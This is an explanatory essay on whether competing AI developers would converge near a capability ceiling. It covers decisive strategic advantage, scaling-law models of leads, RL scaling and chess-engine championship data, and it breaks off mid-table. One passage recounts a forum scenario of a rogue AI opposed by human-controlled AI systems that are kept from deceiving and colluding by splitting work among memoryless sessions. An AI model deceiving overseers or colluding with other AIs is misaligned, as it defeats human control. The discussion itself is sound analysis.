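# Would Rival AI Systems Become Equal Near a Capability Ceiling, and What Would Follow?

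## What is the argument that rival AI systems will end up equal?

In debates about competition over artificial intelligence (AI), convergence means that the performance gap between the leading systems and the ones behind them shrinks. Some people expect convergence because they think AI capability has an upper limit. If more money, chips and talent cannot raise performance beyond a certain level, the first developer to reach that level cannot improve further, and the others can catch up. Chess programs are the usual comparison because the best of them are far stronger than any human and mostly draw with one another. The first developer to reach the limit of AI capability might likewise lead for a short time before others matched it.

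Much policy assumes the opposite. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". People who believe this have a reason to race, which means giving up some safety or money to develop or deploy AI faster than they otherwise would, so that they are ahead of a rival.

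The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA), which his book *Superintelligence* (2014) uses for a superiority, in technology and in other respects, large enough to allow "complete world domination". This standard is demanding, and the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that what meets it depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have given its holder world domination in the year 1000 might not do so today. The entry also says that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it. Mateusz, in a post written at the organisation Convergence Analysis, adds that being much more powerful than an opponent is often not enough. He gives the examples of Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was stronger than its opponents by every measure but, in his judgement, failed.

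If nobody gains a DSA, the result is a multipolar world, in which several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest. The newsletter Understanding AI has forecast a similar outcome, "a pluralistic and competitive economy" rather than a single system that takes over.

Mateusz also separates four claims that advocates of racing tend to treat as one, all of which must hold. The first is that it is possible in theory to build an AI that would give a superpower a DSA. The second is that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the country that gets the DSA. The third is that the United States can build such an AI in present conditions, and soon enough to justify the expense. The fourth is that the attempt remains the best option after China and other countries have reacted to it. The argument from a ceiling challenges the practical claim that the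 United States can get a DSA in present conditions. Even if the United States builds exactly the system it set out to build, and builds it first, it might not get the advantage, because China might reach the same level before the lead has been of any use.

### The argument in steps

1. *Capability has a ceiling*, a level of performance that further investment cannot raise, or can raise only negligibly. Everything else is conditional on this, and nobody knows whether it is true or how high such a level would lie. The question that can be answered is how a shared ceiling would shrink a lead.
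2. *The ceiling is the same for all serious developers.* If one company's limit lay well above another's, because of a secret method for instance, both could stop improving and remain unequal. The evidence on whether today's leads are shrinking, and whether a ceiling is the reason, tests this premise.
3. *Followers can reach it.* They need the money, the chips and the knowledge, and they need the leader not to stop them on the way. The same evidence on today's leads bears on the first part. The second part turns on whether a short lead could be decisive before rivals catch up.
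4. *Near the ceiling, small differences in capability make small differences in outcomes.* Chess engines and other game programs provide the cleanest test, and the harder question after that is whether their results carry over to open-ended competition.
5. *So no one gains lasting dominance, and racing buys little.* This is the conclusion. It could still fail if one side can pull ahead with equally capable systems, if a shifting lead tempts somebody to attack, or if near-equal AI powers turn out to be unstable. Whether racing is worth it when leads do not last depends on all of these.

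If the first three steps hold, they produce equal systems. The fourth step is needed because countries with equal systems can still be unequal in power. For example, two countries might run the same model while one has ten times as many computers to run it on.

The fourth and fifth steps already have a counterpart in writing about the United States and China. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers whether China would expect to be almost wholly disempowered if the United States alone developed artificial superintelligence (ASI). By that the author means that the Communist Party would lose power altogether or that China would stop being a great power. The author thinks China would expect this, but adds that there is no finishing line which the United States could cross a week early and thereby win. What counts is the difference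 in capabilities, and if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its position. The same passage contains the main objection. Once a developer automates AI research, a small lead could grow quickly, so "nearly as good" may not last long enough to protect anyone. (A separate debate concerns whether even gradual progress could end in a DSA.)

### Leads in time and leads in capability

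When people say that one developer is "ahead" of another, they may mean a time lead or a capability gap. A time lead is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. A capability gap is the difference in their performance at the same moment. The two can change in quite different ways.

Suppose the follower is always exactly one year behind the leader. If the leader's yearly scores are 10, 20, 40 and 80, the gap grows from 10 to 20 to 40. If the scores are 10, 20, 30 and 40, the gap stays at 10. If they approach a ceiling of 100, as in 50, 75, 87.5 and 93.75, the gap shrinks from 25 to 12.5 to 6.25.

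A follower can therefore nearly equal the leader without speeding up. It still reaches each level a year late, but the gap in capability shrinks because the leader gains less each year as it nears the ceiling. This convergence happens even if no methods leak and no one makes an extra effort to catch up. It also means we can't tell how large the capability gap is just from knowing that China is a year behind.

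In the last set of numbers, the follower's shortfall from 100 is always double the leader's. When the leader is missing 6.25 points, the follower is missing 12.5. For many purposes this would not matter, since both do the work almost perfectly. But if the missing points stand for security holes that a system fails to find in its own network, the weaker side always has twice as many as the stronger, however close both get to the ceiling, and an attacker may need only one. So the fourth step does not follow from the first three. Whether it holds depends on how performance affects results in the particular contest.

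### The forum origin of the chess comparison

The chess comparison entered this debate through a question about handicaps. The AI safety communicator Robert Miles had compared humanity fighting a superintelligent AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and concluded that there was little point in detailing how the amateur would lose. In June 2023 the blogger titotal posted *When do brains beat brawn in chess* on the discussion site LessWrong, describing an experiment to find out how many extra pieces the amateur would need.

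titotal put their own strength at about 1,100 on the Elo scale, a rating system in which the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. The chess program Stockfish 14 had an estimated rating of 3,549. On those figures titotal's chance of winning an ordinary game was about one in 1.3 million. titotal then removed pieces from Stockfish's side. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. With two bishops gone the results were about even. With a rook gone titotal won about 2% of the time, and needed some fifty games to get the first win. titotal's conclusion was that at some level of material disadvantage no amount of skill is enough, though the post concedes that the experiment gives almost no idea of what an extra queen would correspond to in a real conflict.

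In the board game Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones. A reader asked in the comments whether the number of stones needed to make the game even would shrink as both players approached perfect play. The essayist Gwern replied that it would have to, because the board and the stones stay the same size. Two players far below perfection can be many stones apart, but two players close to it can differ by very little, so the handicap that evens them out approaches zero. He wrote that "there is only one game tree", the complete branching map of every possible sequence of moves.

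The reader then asked whether this implied convergence for "rampant AGI systems" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), and argued that it did. In the reader's scenario, a network of AI systems under human control opposes a rogue AI. To prevent deception and collusion, people would split each job into small pieces and give each piece to a fresh session with no memory of the others. This network would perform worse than one system that saw the whole job. But the reader argued that the missing context has limited value and that greater intelligence has diminishing returns, so controlled systems with more robots and other assets could defeat a smarter opponent.

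This is recognisably the five-step argument, but with different rivals. In the reader's version, the less capable side also has more resources, which provides a good part of the reassurance. A company or country trailing in an AI race may well have fewer resources than the leader, so extending the argument from rogue AIs to rival developers needs separate support.

There is some evidence for Gwern's point within chess. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, rated about 2,400, who estimates that he would break even against a player rated about 1,800 if he started without a knight. He estimates that an 1,800 player could give a knight to a 1,400 player, and a 1,400 player to an 1,100 player. A knight therefore offsets a gap of 600 points near the top of that range but only 300 near the bottom, so a given rating gap takes less material to offset as the players improve. These are one expert's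 estimates for human players, whose ratings are far below those of the best programs. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten made the general point that Elo ratings plateau once there is nothing more to learn about the game.

The main reply to this argument is that life is a much bigger game than chess. One commenter on titotal's post pointed out that anybody can hold any AI to a draw at tic-tac-toe because it has so few positions and moves. Chess has more of both, so intelligence matters more, but the commenter thought chess was still tiny compared with the physical universe. The commenter likened humans in the "game of Real Life" to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess and forgetting half the rules. Another commenter inferred that outside chess "even a small intelligence advantage is probably decisive".

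This reply doesn't refute Gwern's claim about Go. The disagreement is over whether real-world rivals would come close to the conditions in which his claim applies. Another commenter doubted that the size of the game settles even that question. A forecaster far smarter than a meteorologist would hardly do better at predicting the weather on a particular day a year from now, and a single struggle for world domination might be more like that than like a long series of games. None of them offered measurements from outside games.

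### What kind of ceiling?

The people in that exchange were thinking of perfect play, which no one can exceed. But "ceiling" can also mean a point where one technical approach stops improving, the highest score a test allows, or a limit that rivals agree to keep. Only a limit in principle would make the first two steps of the argument hold permanently.

Tic-tac-toe has a limit in principle, because no player can do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. Even a mind of unlimited power can do no better than a careful child. This kind of ceiling makes rivals more equal than any other kind does, because it applies to everyone, no discovery can raise it, and a follower who reaches it cannot fall behind again in that game.

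Rivals can also appear to have reached a capability ceiling when they have only reached the limit of one technical approach. In titotal's experiment, Stockfish chose its moves on the assumption that its opponent would answer perfectly. That works in an even game but poorly without a queen, when the only real hope is that the opponent will blunder. Developers later produced LeelaQueenOdds, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained against a model of strong human players. In March 2025 Kaufman estimated that a human would need a rating of about 2,550 in fast games on the site Lichess to break even with it at queen odds; titotal's rating there was 1,200. A LessWrong reviewer considered the post's main empirical result "severely undermined". Kaufman said of the limits to odds play that "we keep blowing by what we thought those limits were". Rivals who share a method will end up roughly equal when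 it plateaus, but only until one of them finds a better method, and the others may get no warning. Mateusz's scenarios for the AI race include a plateau of this kind, in which the current line of research fails to deliver what its backers expected.

The maximum score on a task or test is a limit of the measurement. Chess websites grade a player's moves by how closely they match the choices of the chess engine Stockfish. The highest possible score is complete agreement with Stockfish, so a player who found a stronger move would lose marks for it. If two developers' AI systems both get full marks on a test, the developers may be equal, or one may be far ahead in ways the test doesn't measure. Rivals who took the scores at face value could wrongly believe they had converged, and a leader who knew better would have little reason to correct them.

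A limit set by agreement is different again, because the parties could go further and choose not to. Two governments might agree, for example, that neither will train a model using more than a fixed amount of computing power. Such a cap would give the follower time to catch up in computing power, though not necessarily in capability, since one side might get more out of the same amount. Once both sides reached the cap, each would also have an incentive to exceed it secretly, because doing so would give it a lead over a rival that had stopped trying to advance. This kind of equality therefore depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing.

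## How does a shared ceiling shrink a lead?

If f(t) is the leader's performance at time t, and a follower traces the same path d years later, the capability gap is

f(t) − f(t − d)

If a rival trails the leader by a short delay of d years, the capability gap between them is roughly d times the leader's yearly gain. That gain shrinks as the leader nears a ceiling, so the same delay produces a smaller gap.

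If the leader's performance doubles every year instead, its lead over the follower doubles too, while the ratio of their performance stays constant. An S-shaped curve grows almost exponentially at first, then levels off towards a ceiling. Its usual formula is the logistic function, f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r sets the steepness and m is the year in which the leader reaches half the ceiling. The table compares the two curves for a one-year delay, with K = 100, r = 1 and m = 5.

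| Year | Doubling: leader | Follower | Gap | S-curve: leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 11.9 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 23.1 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | 64 | 88.1 | 73.1 | 15.0 |
| 9 | 512 | 256 | 256 | 98.2 | 95.3 | 2.9 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 0.4 |

On the S-curve, the gap between rivals is widest around the middle and then shrinks. Both curves show a widening gap for the first few years, so an observer at that stage could not tell which curve the rivals were on, or whether a ceiling would later erase the lead.

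### A follower whose budget never grows

Assuming a fixed delay favors the follower, because it requires the follower to spend what the leader spent a little earlier. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) considered a harder case, in which the follower spends the same small sum on training every year while the leader's spending grows exponentially. They concluded that the follower's "meek" models still end up close to the leader's.

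They measured performance by loss. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text, and its loss is high when it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came. Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing power, or compute, in training. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one step of arithmetic. For models with the best balance between size and training data, the formula is

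L(C) = 1070 · C^(−0.155) + 1.7

where C is the training compute in FLOP. The 1.7 is a floor: human text is partly unpredictable, and no amount of compute removes that part of the loss. The rest is excess loss, which compute does reduce, but with diminishing returns. Ten times the compute cuts the excess by 30%, and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

Hardware gets cheaper, so a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year. Better algorithms have the same effect as multiplying compute by another 2.8 each year. Gundlach and colleagues assume that everyone gets both improvements, but only the leader's investment grows. Training compute for the largest models grew about fivefold a year between 2010 and 2022. Dividing that by the hardware factor of 1.4 gives a growth factor of 3.57 a year for spending. The follower's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 =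 3.92 a year, and the leader's by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14.

Both start with $1,000, which buys roughly 10^20 FLOP. After t years the loss gap is

1070 · [(3.92^t · 10^20)^(−0.155) − (14^t · 10^20)^(−0.155)]

which works out as follows.

| Years | Leader's spending as a multiple of the follower's | Follower's excess loss | Leader's excess loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
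| 1 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | about 70 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 5 | about 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | about 336,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks at about 0.20 after some 3.3 years. By year ten the leader is spending over 300,000 times as much as the follower, and the gap has fallen to about 0.09. Gundlach and colleagues call the peak the inflection point and give a formula for when it comes:

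t = [1 / (α · ln g_i)] · ln[ ln(g_h · g_a · g_i) / ln(g_h · g_a) ]

Here α is the exponent 0.155, and g_h, g_a and g_i are the yearly growth factors for hardware, algorithms and investment. The starting budget does not appear in the formula, so it affects the size of the gap but not the year of the peak. That year depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.057 from an older 2020 scaling law, the formula puts the peak at about nine years, while the paper reports about ten.

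The time until the lead peaks is counted from when the follower's budget last matched the leader's. According to the paper, $1,000 was a leading budget in 2017, and the lead over a follower with the budget of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, peaks in the early to mid 2020s. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief on the paper, suggests that the biggest advantages of huge training budgets may already have arrived. That applies only to followers who stopped keeping up years ago. If a developer at the frontier froze its budget today, by the same formula it would fall further behind for about three years.

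The follower's time lag, meanwhile, never stops growing. In year ten, the follower reaches the loss that the leader had a little after year five, so it is nearly five years behind. In year twenty, it is nearly ten years behind. The lag grows, contrary to what the word "convergence" suggests, because each extra year reduces the leader's loss by less.

The floor slows the leader, but the follower also needs shared progress to catch up. If hardware and algorithms stopped improving for the follower, its excess loss would stay at 0.85 and the gap would grow towards that figure. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a follow-up from the same MIT group, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that a leading company may keep its improvements in algorithms, data or hardware to itself, but argue that convergence still comes in the long run if shared progress does not fall to zero. If little progress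 is shared, though, convergence could take decades instead of the ten years in the original model.

### Running a model instead of training one

Many people who want a capable AI system do not need to train it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore modelled a user with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens for inference, which means running a finished model. From data on falling prices, they estimated that the effective model size this user can afford grows ninefold a year.

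This closes the gap much faster. Under the scaling law, training compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so a ninefold increase in size corresponds to about 81 times the compute. Better training algorithms raise the growth in the user's effective compute to more than 200-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. This estimate counts some of the algorithmic progress twice, but the difference is large. The gap also reaches exactly zero once the user can afford to run the leader's best model.

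For a rival company or country, this result depends on access, because the user catches up by running an AI system that someone else trained, and the leader can refuse to sell or release it. The training model is therefore the safer guide to what a rival could do alone.

The paper's own data are limited. Gundlach and colleagues took scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, from a public ranking by the company Artificial Analysis. The gap in scores between the best model overall and the best one costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had shrunk considerably. That fits the inference model, although any test with a maximum score will show convergence once the leaders get close to that maximum.

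The results were inconclusive when the comparison instead used models with a fixed number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the gap appeared to stay constant or even widen. Parameter counts are a poor stand-in for training compute because developers can train a small model for much longer than usual or have it learn from a larger one. Also, only open models have published counts. Models with 7 billion parameters were at the frontier around 2023, which would put the predicted peak around 2027, so a gap that had not yet closed in 2025 neither contradicts nor supports the theory. The gap between today's leading developers is a separate question.

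### What a small gap in loss can hide

A small gap in loss can include large differences in ability, because loss is an average over all the tokens in a text and most tokens are easy. Suppose that one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum. A model that cannot add and guesses among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3 on that token, while a model that can add has a loss of nearly zero. The ability to add therefore lowers the average loss over the whole text by only 0.0023. The gap of 0.09 in year ten could contain nearly forty separate skills of that kind that the leader has and the follower completely lacks. Gundlach and colleagues raise this problem themselves, using elementary arithmetic as their example. They add that it is worst in adversarial settings, where an opponent has a strong incentive to look for the situations the other side knows least about.

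They also consider how much text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. The number of tokens is inversely proportional to the loss gap, and they take a rise in this number as a sign that the models are becoming indistinguishable. But with their error rate of 5%, the formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap peaks and about 30 in year ten. A real reader would need more, but an ideal observer could still easily tell the two models apart after a decade.

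Fogelson and colleagues generalise the worry by asking which measures of performance converge when one developer's compute grows exponentially faster than another's. If a measure has an upper bound, the gap eventually goes to zero because both sides approach the same limit. If it has no upper bound, then under mild conditions the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Suppose the follower's compute is a^t and the leader's is b^t. Taking the logarithm once gives t · log a and t · log b, which keep moving apart. Taking it again gives log t + log log a and log t + log log b, which differ by a constant, so a measure that grows as log log C leaves a fixed gap.

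But the same skill can often be measured both on a scale with a maximum and on one without. If a single mistake spoils a whole task, a system that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and a system that gets 99.9% right has an even chance at about 693. Their accuracy per step differs by less than one percentage point, but the length of task they can complete differs by a factor of ten. Accuracy converges because it cannot exceed 100%, while task length has no maximum and roughly doubles whenever the error rate halves.

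The "meek" follower may therefore fall further behind in the length of task it can complete, even as it catches up in loss. In the table above, the follower's excess loss is about twice the leader's in year three, when the gap in loss peaks, and seven times the leader's in year ten. If errors fall in proportion to excess loss, which is roughly how Fogelson and colleagues connect the two, the leader could complete tasks twice as long as the follower's in year three and seven times as long in year ten. The gap in task length would more than triple over a period in which the gap in loss more than halves. A customer who checks every step may hardly notice the difference between the two systems, but task length will matter most to one who wants to hand over a month's work.

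One research group wrote both papers, and the second does not retract the first. It predicts a mixed outcome, with concentration in some fields and diffusion in others. It also points out that in a winner-takes-all contest, such as a government contract that goes to the best system, the leader can keep winning with an advantage almost too small to measure.

### Training that goes beyond imitation

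The floor of 1.7 applies to the task of predicting a fixed body of human text. A model that reached it would predict that text as well as anything could. This would not make it as good as possible at proving theorems or breaking into computers, because the text contains only what people have written.

Developers now add reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They also train models on data generated by other models. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their results hold for these methods, where the issue is no longer "how well AIs are learning but what they are learning".

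Later work on RL does find diminishing returns. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour) to study how models improve at mathematics problems. The share of problems solved followed an S-curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_0 is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. So RL can also produce the kind of slowdown that shrinks a lead.

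Not every training run levels off so clearly. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model and fitted both an S-curve and a log-linear curve to each. On a log-linear curve, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Over the original range, the two curves were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended the runs to almost double the compute. The version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the log-linear prediction, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Cheng and colleagues note that Meta has also reported log-linear gains for its model Muse Spark.

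The difference matters for rivals because log C grows faster than log log C. If an ability had no maximum and its log-linear trend continued indefinitely, a leader whose compute grew faster would keep pulling further ahead. If the trend is instead the early part of an S-curve, the lead fades, but we cannot tell from short runs which kind of trend it is.

### Unequal compute and unequal plateaus

The argument for convergence assumes that all serious developers face the same ceiling. The experiments of Khatri and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because the ceiling A varied with the method and the model. One change to the numerical precision of a calculation raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. A rival who did not know about this change could not have reached the higher score by that method, however much it spent on RL. But such secrets may matter less than this example suggests. After the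 researchers combined their best choices into a single recipe, undoing any one of them left the ceiling mostly unchanged.

Limits set by model size are harder to overcome. Khatri and colleagues also ran their recipe on a much larger model, which had a far higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed its performance with a sixth of the RL compute. But larger models take more compute to train in the first place. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers RL outside language modelling, finds that the optimal model size grows as a power of the training compute. A developer with less compute would then do best to train a smaller model, and might have to accept a lower ceiling.

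An advantage in pretraining, the earlier stage of training, also carries over into RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess as an inexpensive test case. They pretrained small language models on records of human games, then applied RL on chess puzzles. Models with better pretraining scored higher after the same amount of RL, and those that had seen more pretraining data also improved faster during RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. They caution that an RL ceiling cannot be identified reliably without very long runs, so their evidence concerns improvement during RL, not the final level of performance.

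Whether the smaller developer stays behind seems to depend on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of openly available models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the score that the best 2% at a given size could reach. For models with 13 billion parameters, the latest estimate was 0.94 on a set of hard mathematics problems, close to the maximum, but only 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear advantage. Small models had started near zero on the mathematics problems, so their apparent limit there rose greatly within a few years without any increase in size. A plateau that seems to depend on size may therefore only reflect the training methods of the time. There is less sign of this on tests of knowledge, perhaps because a small model has less room to store facts.

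Data can also impose a limit. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives a law in which performance depends on whichever is scarcer, training data or the model's capacity. Two developers who had used up the same supply of text would be roughly equal even if one had far more chips, because a larger model would have no more text to learn from. If one of them has private data, or can generate useful data with its own models, they no longer share that limit.

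A developer that cannot obtain more compute may be stuck at a plateau, but this is not a capability ceiling in the strict sense, since more compute would still improve its systems. Suppose that shortages of chips and electricity hold one country at 10^26 FLOP of effective compute and another at 10^25, and that all other progress stops. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gap in loss then stays at about 0.04 permanently, with the weaker country's excess loss 1.4 times that of the stronger. The two would become equal only if shared progress continued until the weaker country also got close to the loss floor, or if the limit were one that compute cannot move, such as perfect play in a game.

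## What do chess engines and other game programs show?

The two best-known chess engines, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, now draw almost every game they play against each other from the normal starting position. Yet Stockfish has won the main computer championship twelve seasons in a row, and a copy of Stockfish with extra time still beats a copy without it. So the best engines get nearly equal results when they start level, even though they still differ in skill. How much of that difference shows up in the results depends on the game's rules and scoring.

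### How Elo ratings work

In the Elo system, a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. The formula also works backwards, so a match score E implies a rating lead of

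D = 400 · log10(E / (1 − E))

An expected score in chess counts a draw as half a point, so it can be higher than a player's chance of winning. The LessWrong post *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* puts Stockfish's rating at 3,700, more than 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's human record of 2,882. At those ratings, Carlsen would score about one point for every hundred that Stockfish scored. According to the post, that one point would almost certainly come from two draws, so he might never win a game.

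The same score can therefore describe very different contests. A player who wins 10 games out of 100 and draws the other 90 scores 55%, and so does a player who wins 55 and loses 45. Both results imply a lead of about 35 Elo points, even though the weaker player loses more than five times as often in the second match. So someone who must not lose even once cannot rely on a small rating gap.

Excluding draws makes the leader look far more dominant. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Schröder recalculated a list of engine ratings this way. Stockfish 13 had won 1,157 of its 1,203 decisive games, or 96%. Many of its opponents were much weaker, so this figure exaggerates its superiority over its closest rivals.

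### Why the best engines draw

Chess has a fixed value, which is the result if both sides play perfectly. Nearly everyone who studies the question thinks that value is a draw, but nobody has proved it. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces and stored it in databases called tablebases, but a game starts with 32 pieces.

Even the claim that White can at least draw is hard to prove. In a 2024 forum debate, Jef Kaan argued that it must be true because White moves first. Blass (2024), in *Chess is a Draw*, replied with a symmetrical position in which the player to move loses because every move makes their position worse. Blass doubted that anyone would prove the claim within ten years, let alone prove that Black can also at least draw.

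Even if a game is a draw with perfect play, imperfect programs will reliably draw only if the rules let a player make small errors without losing. In chess a position is either won, drawn or lost, and a poor move in a drawn position does no lasting harm if the position is still drawn afterward. Engines estimate a player's advantage in units of roughly one pawn. According to a participant in the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating*, an advantage of about 1.00 gives strong engines an even chance of winning or drawing, while positions at 0.80 almost always end in draws. If that is right, an engine can make several slightly inferior moves from a level start and still draw.

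The engines still make errors. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller compared both programs with tablebases for endings of three to five pieces. They counted a move as a mistake only if it changed the result, such as from a win to a draw. When the programs chose moves with their neural networks alone, without looking ahead, Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of winning positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, and Leela in 1.32% and 1.07%.

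Some endings were much harder than others. With a bishop and knight against a pawn, Stockfish's network spoiled 7.5% of the drawn positions and Leela's 3.55%. The researchers then tested both programs in four types of ending, letting them look ahead by examining up to 400 positions per move. Both made far fewer mistakes, and the difference between them narrowed. This fits the argument that rivals become equal near a ceiling, in a part of chess where the ceiling is known exactly. But a tournament engine examines vastly more than 400 positions, so these error rates are a poor guide to its mistakes in a real game.

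Engines also have weaknesses that deeper search does not easily fix. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the other side can never break. The LessWrong post shows a fortress that a beginner can recognise as a draw, but Stockfish evaluates it as winning until its search reaches the draw that follows fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to the post, Leela does no better. Such positions are rare enough that Stockfish's developers have had little reason to fix this, so two engines can share a weakness and still draw with each other.

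Engines get far more time in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets players use engines and allows an average of five days per move. According to the Lichess thread, the ICCF's 33rd World Championship final, which began in 2022, had 126 draws and no decisive games, and the 2024 World Candidates tournament had 136 draws and one decisive game. These counts come from a forum member, not official tables. But Kaan also reported in the other thread that all the games in the championship then under way were draws, except those of a player who had died.

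The Lichess participants disagreed about what the few decisive games meant. One cited a recent loss in a qualifier as evidence that engines could still improve. Another replied that even a weak engine rejects the losing move at once, so the human player must have overruled the engine. The remaining losses at the top of correspondence chess may come largely from human error.

### Why the championship draw rate fell

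Each season of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends with a 100-game superfinal between the two best qualifiers. Draws have become much less common in these matches since early 2021, even though the engines have improved. The table converts the score of each Stockfish victory recorded in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* into an Elo lead.

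| Season | Dates | Stockfish's opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | May–July 2020 | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 24 |
| 20 | Dec 2020–Feb 2021 | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 | 21 |
| 25 | Aug–Oct 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| 27 | Oct 2024–Jan 2025 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
| 28 | June–Sept 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 53 |
| 29 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 63 |

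An organiser, Jeroen Noomen in most of these seasons, selects fifty openings, and the engines play each one twice, swapping colours for the second game. According to a report on season 23 from the African Chess Confederation, engines had become so good that organisers needed heavily biased openings to separate them. If the bias is too great, the opening is "busted" and whichever engine has the better side wins.

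Season 20 shows the effect of bias most directly, because Noomen ordered the openings from least to most unbalanced while the engines and hardware stayed the same. According to *Season 20 superfinal statistics* (2021), a post on a blog that follows the championship, 28 of the first 30 games were draws, but only four of the last ten were.

Comparing seasons 20 and 25 leads to the same conclusion. The draw rate fell from 78% to 50%, but Stockfish's margin over Leela hardly changed, going from six games to four. *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) records that Stockfish won nine of the fifty pairs of games and Leela won five. The final score implies that White won both games in another 18 pairs, so each engine won once. Those pairs account for 36 of the 50 decisive games but had no effect on the margin.

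The best test is to let the engines start from the normal position. During season 28, TCEC also ran a fast match between Stockfish and Leela with no prescribed openings. *Finally LCZero wins Stockfish in 100 games match* (Uski, 2025) reported 99 draws and one loss for Stockfish, which ran out of time in a winning position. The superfinal of the same season had only 43 draws. The comparison is imperfect because the match was faster, but less time should produce more mistakes, so speed is unlikely to explain the extra draws. Two seasons earlier, in the thread where Blass and Kaan were arguing, Uski had reported 100 draws in a 100-game rapid match from the starting position.

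Unbalanced openings therefore explain most of the fall. Part of the drop in season 29 may have come from a change of opponent to Reckless, a relative newcomer. Chessdom reported that Reckless scored 34 points to Stockfish's 35 in the qualifying division. Reckless then lost the superfinal by 41 points to 59.

The unbalanced games also show differences in skill that don't appear in level games. Stockfish and Leela had five wins each after 70 games of the season 20 superfinal, but Stockfish won nine of the last 30 games and Leela won three. Sadler, a grandmaster, attributes this in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* to Stockfish being better both at winning favourable positions and at holding unfavourable ones, and had seen the same thing in the previous season. If the organisers had used only the milder openings, spectators could reasonably have concluded that the two engines were equal.

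Even choosing a level opening is difficult. White won both games 5 and 6, which were supposed to be among the most balanced of the match. Sadler had analysed their opening years before and found that Stockfish showed a clear advantage for White only after a very deep search. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, gave White an expected score of 77.3%. People who rely on one engine to decide whether a contest is level can repeat that engine's mistakes.

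Stockfish won all twelve superfinals from season 18 to season 29, but always by a small margin, with scores from 52% to 59.5%. Luck may have contributed to some of the narrower wins, since the Elo lead implied by 100 games is uncertain by tens of points, but a run of twelve wins is much harder to explain that way. Only the winner gets the title, so a small lead in points was enough for Stockfish to take every championship.

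### What extra time still buys

A match between two copies of the same engine, one with more time, shows how much the extra calculation helps. In a series of such matches in 2021, Stockfish 14 played itself from balanced openings, with one copy getting twice as much time as the other.

| Average seconds per move | Score with double time | Elo lead | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
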